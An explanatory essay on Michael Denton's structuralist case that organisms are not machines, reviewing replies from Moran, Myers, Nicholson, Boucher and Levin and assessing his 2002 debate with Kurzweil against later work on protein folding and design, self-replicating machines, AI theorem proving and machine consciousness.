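Two biologists answered Denton's structuralism in 2016. One of them, the biochemist Larry Moran, objected that if Denton were right, rerunning evolution would produce much the same species, and that nothing in science supports this. He argued that fixed forms may seem plausible to someone comparing vertebrates, but much less so to someone comparing bumblebees with mushrooms. Moran also thought Denton believed that God had chosen the laws, although Denton describes himself as an agnostic.

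In *The structuralist heresy*, the developmental biologist PZ Myers (2016) thought Denton had distorted a respectable idea and Moran had accepted the distortion. Physics does constrain form. An isolated cell tends to become round without genetic instruction because a sphere minimises its energy. In the 1950s, some theorists hoped that a few diffusing chemicals could set up an insect's whole body plan. Biologists later found that intricate networks of genes set up most of it.

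Myers also rejected Moran's charge that structuralists think only about animals. One of their favourite examples is *Acetabularia*, a single-celled alga shaped like a slender mushroom, with its nucleus at the base. Researchers swapped the caps of two species, and each cap gradually took on the shape typical of the species whose nucleus was now below it. The same physical laws applied to both, so something from the nucleus must have caused the difference in shape.

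Denton could reply that genes only determine which physically possible form develops. That is true, but it matters only if very few forms are physically possible, and he has shown this only for protein folds.

### Rejecting the machine without intelligent design

Many philosophers and biologists who have no connection with intelligent design also deny that organisms are machines. In *The Organism as a System*, the philosopher Daniel Nicholson (2026) draws on the Austrian-American biologist Paul Weiss. Weiss used to show students a chick embryo intact, then ground up, then separated into fractions. Grinding destroyed the embryo's organisation but left its material.

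Nicholson thinks the main difference is that a machine keeps the same parts until someone replaces them, while a cell constantly breaks down and rebuilds its parts but keeps its overall pattern. He accepts that organisms contain mechanisms, such as those that copy DNA or contract muscles, but thinks these began as more flexible processes that evolution made rigid, as a stream becomes confined to the channel it has cut. He dismisses vital forces as names for something unknown, and grants that the machine metaphor is often useful in research.

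Nicholson's case is stronger than Denton's argument from folds, and very different. Nicholson thinks lasting forms come from constant activity, whereas Denton starts from timeless shapes. A crystal is as static as a watch, so comparing life to crystals leaves out the activity that Nicholson considers most important.

The philosopher Sandy Boucher (2026), in *What was really wrong (and right) with vitalism?*, asks whether the vitalists had a point. Their life force explained nothing, because all they could say about it was that it made things alive. Driesch, for instance, gave no laws for how it behaved. But they may have been right that mechanistic science cannot fully explain life. Organicists offer organisation as the missing principle, meaning that an organism's parts depend on one another for their activity and existence, and that the whole partly determines how the parts behave.

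Boucher is sympathetic to organicism, without defending it in detail, and describes a notable revival of it in recent biology and philosophy. The revival that Denton and his co-authors thought possible has therefore happened, although biologists still disagree about whether organicists are right. Boucher refuses to rehabilitate intelligent design on the same grounds, because even if evolutionary theory left something out, a designer would be a poor way to fill the gap. Boucher also thinks that organisation could in principle exist in non-living things. If so, organicists can be right about life without showing that the kind of unity they describe is unique to living things.

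Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, has gone further than Denton. In a 2026 paper, *Ingressing Minds*, Levin proposes that forms and behaviours come from a non-physical "Platonic space" and enter physical bodies. One of the findings that led him to this idea came from flatworms that grew two heads after a chemical treatment. When his team cut them up, the pieces grew into two-headed worms, generation after generation.

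In *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology*, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) calls the proposal untestable. He compares it to intelligent design because both treat what biologists cannot yet explain as evidence for something beyond nature. He suggests that the worms may pass on the change because they reproduce asexually. Coyne admits he had not read Levin's paper and was relying on an article in *Quanta*, but his objection applies to the proposal as that article describes it.

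It applies much less to Denton's folds, because chemists can measure the energy of a protein, and an estimate of how many folds exist can turn out to be wrong. Denton uses Platonic forms to separate organisms from machines, while Levin thinks that the same non-physical space supplies patterns of behaviour to cells, animals and AI agents.

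## What did he argue against Kurzweil, and has the argument held up?

Denton argued that no machine has even the basic powers of a living thing, so there is no reason to expect one to have a conscious mind. Since 2002, scientists have done several things he said nobody had done, and computers have become highly capable without coming any closer to being alive. Whether a computer could be conscious is still an open question.

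The debate began in autumn 1998 at Telecosm, George Gilder's technology conference at Lake Tahoe. In *Are We Spiritual Machines? Are We Machines at All?*, William Dembski (2021), a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design, recalls moderating the session. Kurzweil previewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he predicted that computers would overtake human thought and that people would upload their minds into them. In a column for Mind Matters (2021), the Discovery Institute's site on artificial intelligence, Dembski names three respondents: the philosopher John Searle, the biologist Thomas Ray, and Denton.

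In June 2002 the Institute published the debate as a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI*. Denton's chapter is "Organism and Machine: The Flawed Analogy", and Kurzweil answered it in "Applying Organic Design Principles to Machines Is Not an Analogy But a Sound Strategy". Denton disputes only whether such machines are possible. He does not discuss alignment (how to make them pursue the aims people want) or how governments should regulate them.

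### From living things to minds

Denton grants Kurzweil that if organisms are like machines in all important respects, then spiritual machines, meaning conscious ones, are possible. They disagree about whether organisms are like machines in those respects.

Denton gives two reasons for thinking that organisms are not machines. First, organisms have powers no machine has. Cells copy themselves and change form, as when the cells of an embryo turn into neurons and blood cells. Many organisms regrow lost parts, and many of the structures inside cells assemble themselves. Second, the parts of an organism shape one another, as they do in the enzyme ribonuclease, while an engineer makes the parts of a machine separately and then fits them together. Denton concludes that "organisms and machines belong to different categories of being". He also asks why anyone should expect people to build a machine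 with conscious self-reflection if they cannot build one with these lesser powers.

Two steps in this argument are doubtful. The first is from "nobody has built this" to "nobody can". Failure is good evidence of impossibility only if people have tried hard with suitable tools, or if there is a known obstacle. Denton does propose an obstacle, which is that an engineer cannot finish one part and move on to the next if each part depends on all the others. That makes the work harder, but Denton had no proof that it makes it impossible.

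The second step, from life to intelligence, is weaker. Denton treats replication and self-repair as lower stages on the way to a mind, but these abilities do not build on one another in that order. A bacterium can copy itself but cannot do arithmetic, while a pocket calculator can do arithmetic but cannot copy itself. Even in the human brain, the mature neurons that do the thinking almost never divide.

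Denton may see a closer connection between life and mind than this. Mind Matters quotes *The Miracle of the Cell* (2020), where he discusses white blood cells whose behaviour looks intelligent. If a single cell already has a trace of intelligence, it is natural to think that the mind grows out of life. But this would show only that life is one source of intelligence.

### Kurzweil's answers

Kurzweil agreed with Denton that biological design rests on profound principles, but disagreed that only biology can use them. Three years later he repeated most of his reply in "The Criticism from Holism", a section of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) in which he answers Denton by name.

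Kurzweil first answered that wholeness is a matter of degree. Researchers had already modelled several dozen regions of the brain one at a time, which would be hopeless if every part depended closely on every other. Denton had conceded something similar about proteins when he called combinations of folds "Lego-like".

Kurzweil then denied that engineers must build from separate modules. His main example was the genetic algorithm, a program that starts with many random designs, each coded as a string of bits. It tests them, keeps the best, mixes and alters their codes, and repeats this for many generations. Because the program scores each design as a whole, useful changes can appear anywhere in it, and the result often has no clear modules. Denton had written that in an organic whole "the entire undivided unity must be specified together in toto". Kurzweil called this sound advice and said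 engineers like him were already following it.

Dembski objected in *The Primacy of the First Person* that a genetic algorithm succeeds only if an intelligent engineer has carefully chosen what counts as success. This is a fair point against using such programs to show what unguided evolution can do. It does not help Denton, because people trying to build an intelligent machine are free to use their own intelligence.

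Kurzweil's third answer was that emergent properties come from patterns, which are not confined to living matter. Dembski partly agreed, accepting that complex material systems can have properties that nobody can reduce to separate modules, and he gave Denton's account of protein folding as an example. This did not threaten Dembski's position, since he thinks the mind is something beyond matter. Denton could not use that defence, at least not while holding to the naturalism of *Nature's Destiny*. If natural processes produced human beings, he needs to explain why people could never use similar processes.

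Kurzweil and Denton disagree partly about what "machine" means. Kurzweil counts anything that derives from human-directed design as a machine, while Denton means something assembled from independent parts. By Denton's definition, a machine can never be a true whole, but that doesn't rule out growing or training an artificial mind and calling it something else.

Kurzweil was not always fair to Denton. He quotes a passage by Denton about biologists who think the parts of an organism determine the whole, and accuses Denton of ignoring emergence, but Denton was describing a view he rejects.

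Denton and Kurzweil agreed about genes more than either admitted. Denton wrote that nobody can predict an organism's form from its genes alone, and Kurzweil called this essentially correct. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion of the book without Denton, Kurzweil estimated that the human genome compresses to about 24 million bytes, half of which describe the brain. That leaves roughly 10<sup>8</sup> bits for the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> connections, or one bit per million connections. The estimate is rough, but even the full genome of six billion bits is far too small to list the wiring, so it must set up a process of growth and learning that produces the wiring. Kurzweil found this encouraging because it meant that engineers only had to find such a process.

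### Predicting and designing proteins

In 2002 Denton wrote that nobody could infer a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, but Kurzweil reports that in conversation Denton expected a solution, perhaps in a decade. So Denton himself did not think an unsolved problem had to be insoluble.

Kurzweil expected the solution to come from simulating the forces between atoms. He estimated that this would take about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second, and in late 2004 IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer could already do about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup>. This approach worked for small proteins, roughly on Denton's schedule. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used a purpose-built computer to simulate the folding of 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids.

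Larger proteins needed another method and took longer. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, scored a median of 92.4 out of 100 in a contest to predict structures that experimenters had found but not yet published. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold can be wrong, especially about proteins with few known relatives, but it predicts most structures well enough to refute Denton's claim.

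Denton could reply that AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape without explaining why the chain folds that way, and he would be right. AlphaFold learned from a large library of known structures, and it compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch when the chain folds. But the 2011 simulations started from the forces between atoms and reached the folded shape, which is much closer to the explanation a mechanist wants.

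Denton also wrote that nobody had designed a new functional protein of even 100 amino acids. A year later, *Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy* (Kuhlman and colleagues, 2003) described Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold unknown in nature. Its actual structure differed from the design by about 1.2 ångströms on average, less than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. But Top7 had no useful function, so it did not meet Denton's standard.

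Later designs did. In *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* (2023), Yeh and colleagues made a light-producing enzyme of about 120 amino acids. Lauko and colleagues took on a harder task in *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025), designing enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps. Some had folds that no natural enzyme of the same class uses. The team tested the enzymes on chemicals that break apart fairly easily, so the designs do not yet match the best natural enzymes on difficult reactions.

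Lauko and colleagues used a program called RFdiffusion, which starts with a random cloud of amino acid positions and adjusts them all together until they form a plausible protein. This is close to what Denton had said was necessary. He was right that a designer has to deal with the whole protein at once, but that did not mean people would be unable to do it.

### Can a machine replicate?

If very simple machines count, Denton's claim that no machine replicates was already false when he made it. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden blocks with hooks. When he shook a linked pair in a tray of loose blocks, other blocks linked up in the same way. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell built a robot from four cubes that could assemble a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes.

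Both needed a supply of finished parts, and each of the robot's cubes already contained a motor and a processor. A bacterium makes its own parts from simple chemicals. Denton's claim is much more plausible if he meant that kind of replication.

Software replicates more easily. Around 1990 Thomas Ray, who later sat on the Telecosm panel with Denton, wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself inside a simulated computer called Tierra. Some copies contained errors, and shorter programs soon evolved, including parasites of 45 instructions that used the copying code of neighbouring programs. These programs copied only information, and people had to supply the computer. But that may be the kind of copying that matters if intelligence depends on processing information.

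Two later experiments came closer to life by using living material. In 2010 Gibson and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesized a bacterial genome of about 1.08 million letters and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell then multiplied under the new genome's control. In 2021 Michael Levin and colleagues reported that xenobots, small clusters of frog cells, could push loose cells into piles that grew into new clusters. The process normally stopped after one or two generations, but it continued for up to four when the team used an AI program to choose a better shape for the clusters.

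Xenobots are machines by Kurzweil's definition because people designed their shape. Denton can fairly reply that the researchers borrowed the powers he had said nobody could build. The frog cells were already alive, and Gibson's team relied on the membrane and protein-making equipment of an existing bacterium. A useful test in Nicholson's *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013) is that an organism acts to keep itself going, while a machine serves the purposes of whoever made or uses it. Xenobots do some of both, so they blur Denton's boundary but are not a clear counterexample to it.

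### Intelligence without life

Denton was right in 2002 that nothing anyone had built showed intelligence remotely like ours. Dembski, writing around the same time, knew of no program that understood language better than a three-year-old. Kurzweil said in the July 2002 chat that machines were not yet close to passing the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation.

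Neither Denton's statement nor Dembski's is still true. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This solved one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves credit for the method. In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that the proof takes five pages.

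The AI systems that prove theorems cannot heal, grow new hardware or build copies of their chips, so advanced reasoning does not require the powers Denton called lesser. He could reply that proving theorems is only a small part of human intelligence. That is true, but he gave no reason to think machines could do it before they could replicate.

Modern AI supports Kurzweil's reply about design. He expected genetic algorithms to match the complexity of human intelligence within about two decades, but the systems that succeeded are mainly neural networks, which learn by repeatedly adjusting a huge number of internal values called weights to reduce their errors. Nobody designs the weights one by one, and how each should change depends on all the others. A single weight is useless outside the network, though it does keep its value, whereas a fragment of ribonuclease loses its shape on its own.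 Neural networks therefore have some of the wholeness that Denton thought only organisms could have.

Ray's criticism of Kurzweil has held up better than Denton's. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, Ray argued that nobody could copy a brain into a computer, because a brain works through chemistry that a computer lacks. He asked readers to imagine robots that know nothing of organic life and receive a flask of methane, ammonia and water. The robots might think of making molecular switches from these, but they would never think of neurons. Ray thought people would find it just as hard to imagine intelligence in a computer, and that if it ever appeared, it would be alien to us. As he expected, today's systems did not come from copied brains, but they are less alien than he predicted because they learned largely from human writing.

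Denton does not appear to have said anything more about AI in public. His later remarks on Mind Matters concern other subjects, such as fire and human genetics. When the site asked whether people could breed for higher intelligence by selecting embryos, he said it would not work because genes have many connected effects, which is the same kind of objection he had made to Kurzweil.

### What about consciousness?

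Denton asked about conscious self-reflection, and no mathematical proof can answer that question. A computer might reason as well as a person and still have no experience of doing so. Searle had similarly argued against Kurzweil that a program can follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word.

Kurzweil accepted that consciousness is different from ability. In the 2002 chat he said that nothing in biological systems was beyond the reach of nonbiological ones, but also that nobody can observe another being's experience directly. He predicted that people would come to accept machines as conscious, which he called a "political and psychological prediction". So his reply to Denton gives much more reason to expect capable machines than conscious ones.

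Experts still disagree about whether machines can be conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for the magazine Noema, the neuroscientist Anil Seth notes that the philosopher David Chalmers thinks conscious machines may be possible fairly soon, while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks they already exist. Seth is doubtful and defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on features of living things. He suggests that a system may have to be alive to have experiences. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* has published his academic version of the argument with 50 commentaries.

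This is the best defense of Denton's step from life to mind. Seth can accept that computers reason well, because his claim is only about experience. Denton tied reasoning and experience together. He also did not explain why a being that cannot replicate or regenerate should be unable to feel.
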